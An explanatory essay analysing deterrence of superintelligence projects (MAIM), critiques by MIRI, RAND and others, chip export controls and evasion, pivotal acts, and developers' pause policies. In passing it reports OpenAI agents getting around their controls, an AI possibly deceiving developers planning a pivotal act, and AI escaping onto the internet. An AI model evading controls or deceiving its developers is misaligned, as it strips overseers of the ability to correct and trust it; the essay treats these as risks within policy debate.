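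MAIM is partly a forecast that if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that a state that foresees this will hold back. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines MAIM mainly as a forecast. Hendrycks and his co-authors also advise governments to keep their AI projects vulnerable to sabotage and to agree on rules for it. This advice could be bad even if the forecast is right, since states might attack each other's projects without anyone becoming safer.

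### Two fears and a ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a rival's superintelligence would be dangerous whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that controlled it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could copy them, and might find a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. Losing control of it would endanger everybody, including the rival's own allies.

Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. They argue that this could turn a lead of a few months into an unbeatable one while few people were checking the systems' work.

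The response they describe starts mildly and gets harsher.

| Step | Who would know | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Ideally nobody | Find out how far the rival has got |
| Covert sabotage | The rival might suspect it | Slow the project without a public crisis |
| Open cyberattack | Everyone | Disable the project for longer |
| Strikes on data centres | Everyone | Destroy the chips and buildings |
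| Wider hostilities | Everyone | Make the rival suffer by hitting things unrelated to AI |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, published one of the first detailed critiques, *Refining MAIM* (2025). It points out that the milder steps give the rival a chance to back down and let the attacker find out whether it needs the harsher ones. Wider hostilities would target the rival's other assets, which is punishment rather than denial (wrecking the AI project itself), and MIRI considers this much more likely to escalate out of control.

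Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest several ways to keep deterrence by threat of sabotage stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond to them. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. They would also avoid protecting the data centres so heavily that a rival took it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Finally, they would let rivals verify where their chips are and what their data centres are doing, so that nobody attacked a data centre that was only running services for customers.

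Deliberately leaving valuable facilities exposed has a precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to attack.

### Secret sabotage and public threats

Covert sabotage comes early on the escalation ladder because secrecy makes it easier for the victim not to retaliate. But deterrence requires each government to know that the other is ready to attack, and to know that the other knows it too. AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney count this shared understanding among seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they observe that governments do not yet think about AI in these terms.

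Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not require attribution because it does not depend on retaliation. A developer that expects its project to be sabotaged has less reason to start, whoever the saboteur is. This is right for deterrence by denial. But they also want sabotage to send a message. They describe early attacks as telling the rival that it has crossed a line, and escalating ones as showing "rising discomfort". A developer whose training run fails for no visible reason does not get that message. If it suspects sabotage but cannot tell who did it, it does not know which line it crossed or whom to negotiate with.

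A government could partly solve this problem by making the general threat in public and keeping each operation secret. It could also privately admit an attack to the target, as Israel apparently did with Syria in 2007. But revealing a cyber capability would still tend to spoil it, because the rival could patch the flaw it exploits. Displaying missiles gives the rival no similar fix for its data centres. A state can therefore most convincingly display its ability to carry out physical attacks, which are also the most likely to start a war.

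Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, raised another problem with threats of sabotage in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A state that stops its project because of a threat loses what a successful attack would have destroyed, so it may as well carry on.

In the inequality used earlier for threats and assurances, (*t* − *a*)*L* > (1 − *t*)*G* − *C*, *L* is the damage an attack does beyond destroying the project. Under pure denial, *L* is close to zero, apart from the wasted investment. The left side is then negligible, and the threat works only if *C*, the reward for stopping, is greater than (1 − *t*)*G*. If superintelligence is worth 100 to the state and sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, the reward for stopping must be more than 10.

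Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, it might choose less dangerous methods, and its efforts to protect itself would reveal its intentions. These benefits are real, but they come from slowing and steering the state, so RAND's objection still holds against MAIM as a way to prevent superintelligence. A better answer would be to raise *C*. If stopping meant that the state's rival stopped too, the reward could easily exceed 10, but the state would need a way to check that the rival had stopped.

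### Red lines and false alarms

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and the first three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. The target must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, the enforcer must be able to detect when the target crosses it, and both must understand where it is. Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research.

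MIRI considers this dangerously late, because by then a developer might be very close to a decisive advantage, and a foreign government would have to notice, decide and act in the time that remained. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks a recursion could take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time. Neither side can settle the disagreement by observation, and an enforcer that plans around the longer estimate will not be able to try again if the shorter one is right.

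Gradual change is also a problem. Developers hand over research to AI a little at a time, so there may be no particular day when they clearly cross the line. MIRI, like Wildeford and Delaney, compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes so little at each step that no single step seems worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. The generals left their response and its exact threshold vague, but everyone would notice if the American power grid went down. A foreign government might not know that anything had happened in a rival's AI research, so the example is less helpful there. The objection stands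 unless governments can agree on a line that is easier to see.

An earlier line would help, but one early enough to be safe would rule out much ordinary commercial progress. MIRI points out that AI models improve broadly, so a model built to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research as well. Models can also gain abilities after training, through further adjustment or better software around them, in ways their developers don't foresee. MIRI is willing to give up that commercial progress, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep the benefits of continued development, and this is perhaps the deepest disagreement between them.

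In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies can count chips and data centres, but satellite photographs don't reveal a better algorithm. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose low cost surprised officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. Monitoring is also difficult because at least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, often at several sites, and Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate. Spying might also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent, because an agent who reports on a rival's progress can also steal the research.

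False alarms could outnumber correct ones even if an intelligence agency detects most real recursions. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival has started a recursion. The agency would detect a real recursion 90 per cent of the time, and raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when there is none. In 1,000 such situations, it would raise 45 correct alarms from the 50 real recursions and 95 false alarms from the other 950 cases, so only about a third of its alarms would be correct.

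A government might still act on these alarms. If it thinks missing a real recursion is more than about twice as bad as attacking an innocent project, it does better to attack after every alarm. Anyone who accepts MAIM's premises believes it is far more than twice as bad. In Jelnov and colleagues' model, poor intelligence also made the enforcer more aggressive.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right, and their proposal includes inspections to reduce that danger. But MIRI pointed out that the argument is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspection, while the threat works only if the enforcer can already tell when a rival has crossed the line. The enforcer could avoid this problem by threatening something it can see, such as ordinary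 data centres, but that is much closer to blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to prefer mutual visibility to a race that each side treats as a national emergency. They may be right, but the earlier cases give limited support. Iraq accepted intrusive inspections only after losing a war, and Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence. Neither the United States nor China has comparable leverage over the other.

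### How much delay sabotage could buy

Developers save copies of a model during training. MIRI notes that if somebody corrupts a training run, the developers can go back to the last good copy and lose only the work done since. MIRI also says that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. An attack meant to destroy chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware with different owners, and somebody would probably turn off the power before it spread far. In tabletop exercises, the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both countries have continued more slowly, though MIRI admits that the sample is small.

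Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move its training to another one, divide the work among many sites, or put it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think these workarounds would be slow and expensive. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are difficult to bury. Security at most laboratories is lax. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years, and that a developer that tried to protect itself against all this would fall behind its competitors.

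The two sides are partly describing different attacks. Corrupting software might delay a developer by days or weeks, while destroying its chips could delay it much longer if replacements were scarce. The long delays that Hendrycks and Khoja mention come from the supply chain, and governments already withhold chips openly through export controls. The objection therefore still applies to covert sabotage but is much weaker against attacks on hardware. An enforcer that wants a long delay will probably have to act openly.

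Sabotage by both sides can also widen the leader's advantage. Suppose the leading state is 20 months from superintelligence and its rival is 26 months away, and each cuts the other's pace by a quarter. The leader then needs about 26.7 months and the rival about 34.7, so the gap grows from six months to eight. Everybody has more time to work on safety, which helps with the fear of losing control, but the trailing state is no better protected against domination than before and may be worse off.

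In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM says that stealing a rival's model is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft does narrow the gap, but if the developers can barely control the model, it also leaves a second government trying to control it.

### Striking early and nuclear escalation

Under nuclear deterrence, a government loses little by confirming that an attack is real before it responds, because its submarines would survive a surprise attack. Under MAIM, waiting is dangerous because the rival may finish its project or move it somewhere safer. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM "a sort of hyperactive Mutually Assured Destruction", with a constant danger of pre-emptive action.

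Arnold describes how fear of an attack could lead each side to attack first. If a government suspects that its rival thinks the government is close to superintelligence, it may expect an attack soon and see reason to strike first. The rival can reason the same way. Arnold also mentions that a breakthrough could happen within hours or days, which would leave almost no time to check these suspicions.

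Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might attack early or by mistake, but attribute this risk to the technology. A nuclear power with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it saw no hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's best models. Sabotage gives it a milder option. This resembles the argument that Stuxnet kept Israel from bombing Iran, and it has the same weakness, since the milder method must work well enough, and for long enough, to keep the state using it from escalating. An agreed escalation ladder might reduce the pressure to strike early but would not remove it, because striking first would still bring an advantage.

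Each escalation also invites retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering an attack on an American AI project would have to weigh the risk of nuclear war. They might decide to risk American domination instead, and if the American government expected this, the threat of sabotage would not deter it.

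Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms will change. Nuclear deterrence, for example, would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930. They regard a bid for total dominance as aggression, and sabotage in response as self-defence. As more officials come to see superintelligence projects this way, they will find it easier to justify attacking them.

The escalation objection still largely stands. Norms may well change, but that does not remove the danger of escalation before they do, or from a victim that sees the matter differently. Hendrycks and Khoja's own example also works against them. If vague nuclear threats have protected the American power grid from cyberattack, similar threats could protect American data centres from the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

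Whether a state should run such risks depends on how much it has to fear. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would lead to world domination, because progress might be steady enough that nobody gets far ahead, a trailing country could steal the leading models, and nuclear forces might remain secure. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could overturn all of these assumptions. They also expect intelligence agencies to take the possibility seriously, because their job is already to spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. MIRI asks why, in that case, nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage against AI projects beyond export controls.

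### Force under a treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed attacks on data centres two years before MAIM. In a March 2023 article for *TIME*, he called for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI development. He said that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement broke the limit, and should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce it. Many readers forgot that the airstrikes were meant to enforce an international agreement.

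Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have since worked out what such an agreement might contain. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people could keep using today's safe applications. Verification is central to the plan because the two countries do not trust each other.

The treaty's main advantage over MAIM is that it declares a limit on the size of training runs in advance, and the limit applies long before anyone has a decisive weapon. MIRI suggests watching chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor than automated research. Inspectors could also resolve some doubts that would otherwise lead to an attack. A government that demands restraint under the treaty also observes the same limits, which is a form of assurance.

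Some writers describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one state values the possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). The state should hold back only if *q* is above two-thirds, so Washington or Beijing would need a lot of trust in the other to do so.

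Now suppose that inspectors have a one-in-four chance of catching a state that races alone, and that the treaty's members then force it to stop. If caught, the cheat gets 1, and the state that kept its promise gets the full 4. Racing alone is now worth 2.5 on average instead of 3, and holding back alone is worth 1 instead of 0. The state should hold back if *q* is above 0.4. With inspection and force together, the treaty can survive with less trust, though it still needs some.

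The example assumes that members can force a cheat to stop, but enforcement is the weakest part of any such treaty. An airstrike on a single illegal data centre in a small country would resemble Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, but a strike on the United States or China would carry the same nuclear risk as one under MAIM. The most believable penalty for a great power is that the other members will abandon their own limits, which would restart the race. If better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, as DeepSeek's did, the limit also has to come down over time, and smaller data centres are harder to find.

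The disagreement between MIRI and the defenders of MAIM is narrower than it sounds. Both want inspections backed by force. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will not accept inspections until the threat of sabotage gives them a strong reason to, so deterrence has to come first. MIRI wants the agreement to come first, and wants it to stop the work much earlier.

American and Chinese leaders have so far agreed only to talk. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further discussions. They were due to hold talks on AI governance in Washington in September. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, said beforehand that he did not expect a breakthrough and that the best outcome would be for both sides to find the talks constructive.

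If a data centre failed and its owner suspected sabotage, a working channel could let one government ask the other about it before retaliating. That would partly address Wildeford and Delaney's worry about misread threats. But a channel sets no limits on AI development and provides no inspections, so it would give neither side a way to check what the other says.

### The CNAS report and the headlines

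In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Stokes, who had worked on national security under President Obama. Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, exists or soon will. He considers how the United States and China might behave while both pursue AGI, when one is about to get it, when only one has it, and when both do.

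News outlets focused on the possibility of an attack. The headline of TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributes that advice to a former Obama official. But in the passages TechRadar quotes, Stokes lists what a state that has fallen behind could do. It could try to sabotage "the leading state's AGI systems" or, as a final option, use missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous choice. TechRadar also says Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, although he explicitly avoids predicting whether it will arrive.

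Stokes recommends that Washington hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He wants the government to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes, including strikes before China has AGI. This is still serious planning for an attack, because officials would have to work out which facilities to hit, with which weapons, and what intelligence would justify a strike, while weighing the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called strikes based on how China might use its data centres in future "the height of recklessness".

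Stokes gives less support to MAIM than the headlines imply. He thinks AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. A government that doubts AGI would automatically bring dominance has less reason to attack early.

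Exercises could show whether American officials would attack early, and RAND has already held some. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. That response would have meant bypassing the normal government procedures in which somebody might notice a false alarm. The players' choices depended heavily on their assumption about AGI, so players in an exercise that begins by assuming a decisive advantage will tend to find reasons for a strike.

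The report also mixes concern for safety with the pursuit of American advantage. Stokes thinks AGI could affect the two countries' rivalry in five ways, one of which is loss of control, and he recommends opening diplomatic channels with China. But he also wants the United States to keep its resources and technology from helping Chinese AI, and to prepare to steal AGI if China gets it first. A Chinese official who read these recommendations together would have little reason to think that caution about AGI would satisfy Washington.

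The Chinese reaction supports this, although it came from a newspaper, not the government. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Communist Party's English-language tabloid Global Times, calls talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It points to CNAS's long record of advising the American government and expresses fear that such ideas could become official policy. It also quotes Stokes's remark that policymakers should "work backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he was after influence, but he was talking about how an earlier generation of officials learned about nuclear weapons before making policy for them.

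MAIM requires rivals to learn of this kind of planning, since a secret readiness to attack can't deter them. The editorial shows how a rival can interpret the same plans as proof of hostility. It calls for international cooperation on AI but does not suggest that China might hold back to avoid an attack.

### The Gulf data centres

By the time Stokes was writing, Iranian drones had already struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes came in early March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran. The Intercept (2026) describes them as the first deliberate attack on private companies' data centres in military history, and quotes a statement that they "caused structural damage, disrupted power delivery to our infrastructure".

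*Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Iran hit two sites in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Damage was moderate, but the outage disrupted banking, consumer apps and other services across the region. On 11 March a strike in Tehran hit a data centre linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary records for Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

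These attacks show that an ordinary commercial data centre is an easy target for a state with drones. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) notes that such buildings are protected against intruders but not against drones and missiles. Moderate damage caused wide disruption because banks and shops need their computers to work every minute.

The strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf are very weak evidence that bombing can stop a frontier AI project, although TechRadar cites them as evidence that it can neutralise AI systems. The sites provided cloud computing to customers throughout the Middle East. A training run has no customers waiting for it, and its developers can resume from a saved copy, so an interruption of a few days would delay them by roughly a few days. The extent of the Gulf outage is therefore not a reliable way to estimate how much a similar attack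 would delay a training run.

In another respect, a training project might be more vulnerable than Amazon was. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that training a model can take a cluster of more than 100,000 specialised chips, and that a single run may soon need up to a gigawatt of electricity. A bank can move its software to another cloud site, but few places have a spare cluster of that size. If a strike destroyed the chips or the power equipment, the project might stop for months, though the Gulf strikes did not test this.

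The Iranian attacks also did not test whether a state could attack a data centre without starting a war, since Iran was already fighting one. Iran hit American property close to its own territory and was not trying to restrain anybody's AI. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Revolutionary Guards later threatened Stargate, a large AI data centre in the Emirates, if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid. That was a threat to punish an attack on the grid and had nothing to do with AI safety.

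The strikes may nevertheless make MAIM harder to establish. Companies with data centres near a hostile state now have good reason to spread them out and protect them, whatever they think about superintelligence, and a rival may be unable to tell these precautions from preparations to seek dominance. CSIS wants the American government to deter attacks on data as well as on people, but MAIM would need the same government to leave its most advanced data centres open to attack.

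## Staying ahead in order to restrain others

An enforcer that does not want to bomb its rival's data centres, and does not trust the rival to keep a treaty, can try to stay ahead in AI. It hopes that if it builds the most powerful AI first, it can take the time to be careful and then stop others from being careless. The United States had a similar lead with the atomic bomb until 1949, but that lead never gave it control over the Soviet project.

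### Chip controls and the ways round them

The United States used open denial in October 2022 when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to make Chinese development slower and more expensive. A Chinese laboratory can't gain access to the chips by adopting better safety measures, so the controls may slow it down but give it no reason to be careful.

Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* describes several rounds of tightening and loosening these rules since 2022. Chinese companies have had four main ways to get American computing power.

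| Route | How it worked | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|
| Chips just under the limit | Nvidia, the leading American designer, made weaker chips that the first rules allowed | Tightened the limits in 2023 |
| Smuggling | Buyers in other countries sent servers on to China | Charged 17 people, and in November 2026 required licences for five more countries |
| Renting | Data centres in South-East Asia sold computing time to Chinese companies | Required licences for chips in large data centres that serve them, from November 2026 |
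| Licensed sales | Nvidia applied to sell its H200, an advanced chip but not its best | Approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026 |

The smuggling can be elaborate. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. They allegedly sold servers to a Bangkok company that shipped them on. To fool inspectors, they used a hair dryer to peel labels off the real servers and stuck the labels on dummies, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* (2026) puts the value at $510 million, perhaps because it counts only part of the sales. Officials think Nvidia should have noticed that the Bangkok company had nowhere to put so many servers.

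Engadget also relays a Bloomberg report that American officials think smugglers have brought at least 115,000 restricted chips into China. That many chips in one place would be enough for a very large training cluster, but they would be much less useful for a single training run if scattered over dozens of data centres. The figure is rough, since it matches the planned capacity of data centres in western China and comes from unnamed officials.

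Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used to say there was no evidence of chip smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believes it happens (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Enforcement has been slow. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips, in 2024 and inspected its premises in June 2025 (MeriTalk, *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*), but put it on a trade blacklist only in November 2026. In its statement on the case, the government cited 17 defendants in six other smuggling investigations but announced no charges against Megaspeed (Business Today, *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*).

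Renting was easier than smuggling because it appeared to be legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rules banned exporting chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not say whether renting them out counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in overseas data centres.

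The new rule covers data centres that give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that this limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies there that meet reporting requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government now maintains that renting had been illegal since 2023, but few companies seem to have been aware of any such ban.

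Licensed sales may matter more than smuggling. In six months the government approved the sale of almost eight times as many chips as officials think have been smuggled. The approved chips may not have arrived, and smugglers often deal in newer models. Even so, the government requires a licence for 750 rented chips while approving 900,000 for sale, which is hard to explain as a single plan to keep China behind.

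American models are still ahead. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points in late September 2026. Xiaomi said that month that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro had scored 46.3, slightly ahead of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. This comparison includes only Chinese models that anyone can download, and the index can't measure unreleased models from either country. The gap also doesn't show how well the controls work, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them, and some Chinese companies trained on American chips anyway.

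The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, much as sabotaged parts pushed Iran to make its own centrifuges. Nvidia says Huawei has improved so much that Chinese buyers no longer need to smuggle. But Nvidia benefits from this argument because it wants to sell more to China, and the smuggling suggests many buyers still prefer its chips.

### What a lead is for

The safety argument for the controls is that a lead gives developers time for safety work. Suppose that American developers are 12 months ahead, and that making a new model safe takes an extra six months. They can do the work and still finish six months ahead. If smuggled and rented chips reduce the lead to four months, a developer that does the work finishes two months behind its rival. The controls may also reduce the number of advanced projects to worry about.

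Officials more often defend the controls as a way to win. Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the December hearing, spoke of "preserving our sovereignty and dominance for generations to come", according to a machine-generated transcript in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, cited national security and American leadership in the technology to justify the new rule. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang agrees that America must win, but he thinks it should do so by having the whole world build on American technology.

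If chip controls were designed mainly for safety, the American government would probably also limit American developers and tell China which precautions could get it more chips. The motive makes little difference to a Chinese laboratory that is short of chips today. It matters more once American developers have a comfortable lead, because a government that wants dominance will press them to extend it, leaving no spare time for safety.

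### Pivotal acts

Some people who worry about AI want a developer, rather than a government, to restrain others. In a "pivotal act", the first developer of powerful AI takes a single step that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous system. A common example is melting the factories that make AI chips.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes and rejects the argument that the first developer of AGI should use its AI to shut down the other developers. According to this argument, AGI could cause human extinction if its developers are careless, and even if the first developer is careful, another will eventually be careless unless something stops them. The first developer could hack into the others' systems, send tiny robots to destroy their chips, turn the public against them with automated media campaigns, or threaten them.

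Small risks add up across many projects, which makes the argument stronger than it may sound. If ten other projects each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, however cautious the first developer is.

Critch accepts the danger but denies that the developer has to deal with it alone. A company will probably build other things that surprise people before it reaches AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not taken the danger seriously, and those outsiders can help to regulate everyone. In the example, rules that reduced each project's risk to 1 per cent would cut the total risk to about 10 per cent without an attack on anybody.

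He also thinks that the intention does harm long before anyone can act on it. A company planning to shut down its competitors has to hire people who are comfortable being hostile to the rest of the world, and other institutions will not want to work with it. As it grows, its staff will suspect new colleagues who do not share the plan. If the company gets a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them or defend itself. The AI they rely on for the attack might also be deceiving them.

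Competitors are likely to find out about a plan for a pivotal act, since employees change jobs. They then have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, which makes them hurry and take more risks. A pivotal act also shuts down careful and careless projects alike, so competitors have no assurance of being spared and gain nothing by becoming more careful.

Critch thinks humanity should develop the means to destroy dangerous hardware, perhaps devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, for emergencies such as an AI that has escaped onto the internet. But he doesn't think AI developers should be the ones planning to use them.

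One commenter on Critch's article wrote that supporters of pivotal acts are much more pessimistic about persuading governments, rather than making a logical mistake. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help, the commenter argued, if they can't get the United Nations to care. Another suggested that supporters know a pivotal act would probably fail but think regulation is even less likely to work. A third questioned the premise, which Critch accepts, that one careless project would be fatal. This commenter argued that a safe AI might protect people by making vaccines quickly, deterring attackers or helping rivals to compromise, but admitted that precautions take time and that a careless project might overtake the safe one.

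The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether evidence of danger can get governments to act in time. If it can't, Critch's alternative fails, but his objections to the plan still stand, because a company that everyone fears might provoke the catastrophe it was trying to prevent.

### Pausing only when ahead

Developers can also restrain themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

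This condition is reasonable in one respect, because if a cautious company stops while equally advanced competitors carry on, it may mainly let a less cautious one build the dangerous system. But the condition is hardest to meet in a close race, which is also when developers are most tempted to cut corners. Two equally advanced companies with this policy will both keep going even if both would rather stop. The policy also makes getting ahead look like a safety measure, and a company can't easily measure its lead over competitors that keep their best models secret.

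An agreement to slow down together would avoid this problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match that step.

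Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". OpenAI did pause training of its latest models that month after its agents got around its controls, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Like Anthropic's old pledge, the pause depended on safeguards, and OpenAI did not make it conditional on having a lead or on anyone else stopping. But the pause followed an incident, so it is weak evidence of whether a company would stop before one.

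OpenAI's 2018 charter offered another way out of a close race. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A company that kept this promise would give up its chance of winning, which may be why other companies have been slow to copy it.

### Three responses to a rival's AI

Governments face a similar choice when they are falling behind. One analysis sets out three responses for a government that is more than 75 per cent sure its rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years.

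The government could let the rival proceed. This avoids a war but leaves the government exposed to whatever the rival does, including deploying the technology carelessly or using it to impose its values permanently. Great powers have sometimes accepted decline peacefully, as Britain did when the United States overtook it and the Soviet Union did between 1989 and 1991, but they more often resist it.

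A state could coerce a rival with sanctions, then covert operations, and finally military strikes. Each tends to delay a determined rival without stopping it, which makes the next step tempting. Iran was the analysis's example of this sequence, and the strikes of 2025 and 2026 have since extended it.

Or it could seek an agreement before the rival deploys anything. One clause would forbid deployment of a system until its developers had shown it was safe. Another would specify what the system may be used for. Most governments would accept medical research and clean energy, but few would accept the promotion of one country's ideology. Research in fundamental physics would be harder to agree on because it might produce new weapons. To check compliance, the two states could give each other advance notice of large training runs, or fit the hardware with locks that require permission from both.

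The analysis's case for agreement is that acquiescence is unlikely and coercion could be catastrophic. This supports agreement only as the least bad option, and doesn't establish whether either side could prove it was keeping its word. The case also depends on the government knowing how far its rival has got, which intelligence agencies have often misjudged. If they overestimate the time left, the rival might deploy the technology before the negotiators reach an agreement.

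### The race that defeats itself

Many supporters of a race accept that an agreement would be better but think it is unattainable. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) answers them using their own assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed states. The second is that governments are rational, care most about survival, and understand what superintelligence would mean.

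If both assumptions are true, a rival will see an American project as a threat to its existence and may attack before the project is finished. The United States could avoid an attack in only three ways. Its rivals might fail to notice the danger, but then they would not be racing either. The United States might hide its progress, but construction, electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably give it away. Or its rivals might hold back because they thought they could still win, but this requires a close race.

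A close race leaves no spare time for safety, but a lead long enough to allow six months of careful work is also long enough to alarm the rival. This is the main difficulty with using a lead to restrain others. Good security has a similar drawback, because it protects the lead by preventing the rival from stealing the leader's research, but also gives the rival more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman see two further dangers even if nobody attacks. Gradual improvement would give other countries time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave developers very little time to learn to control it. The second danger is that the few people in charge of a system that could overpower foreign armies could also use it to overpower opponents at home, and might end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

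They also show why a rational government might race anyway. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if Washington holds back. If Washington considers the two outcomes equally bad, racing looks safer. But an agreement with enough inspection to bring the chance of China building it below 10 per cent would make holding back the better choice, even if some risk of cheating remained.

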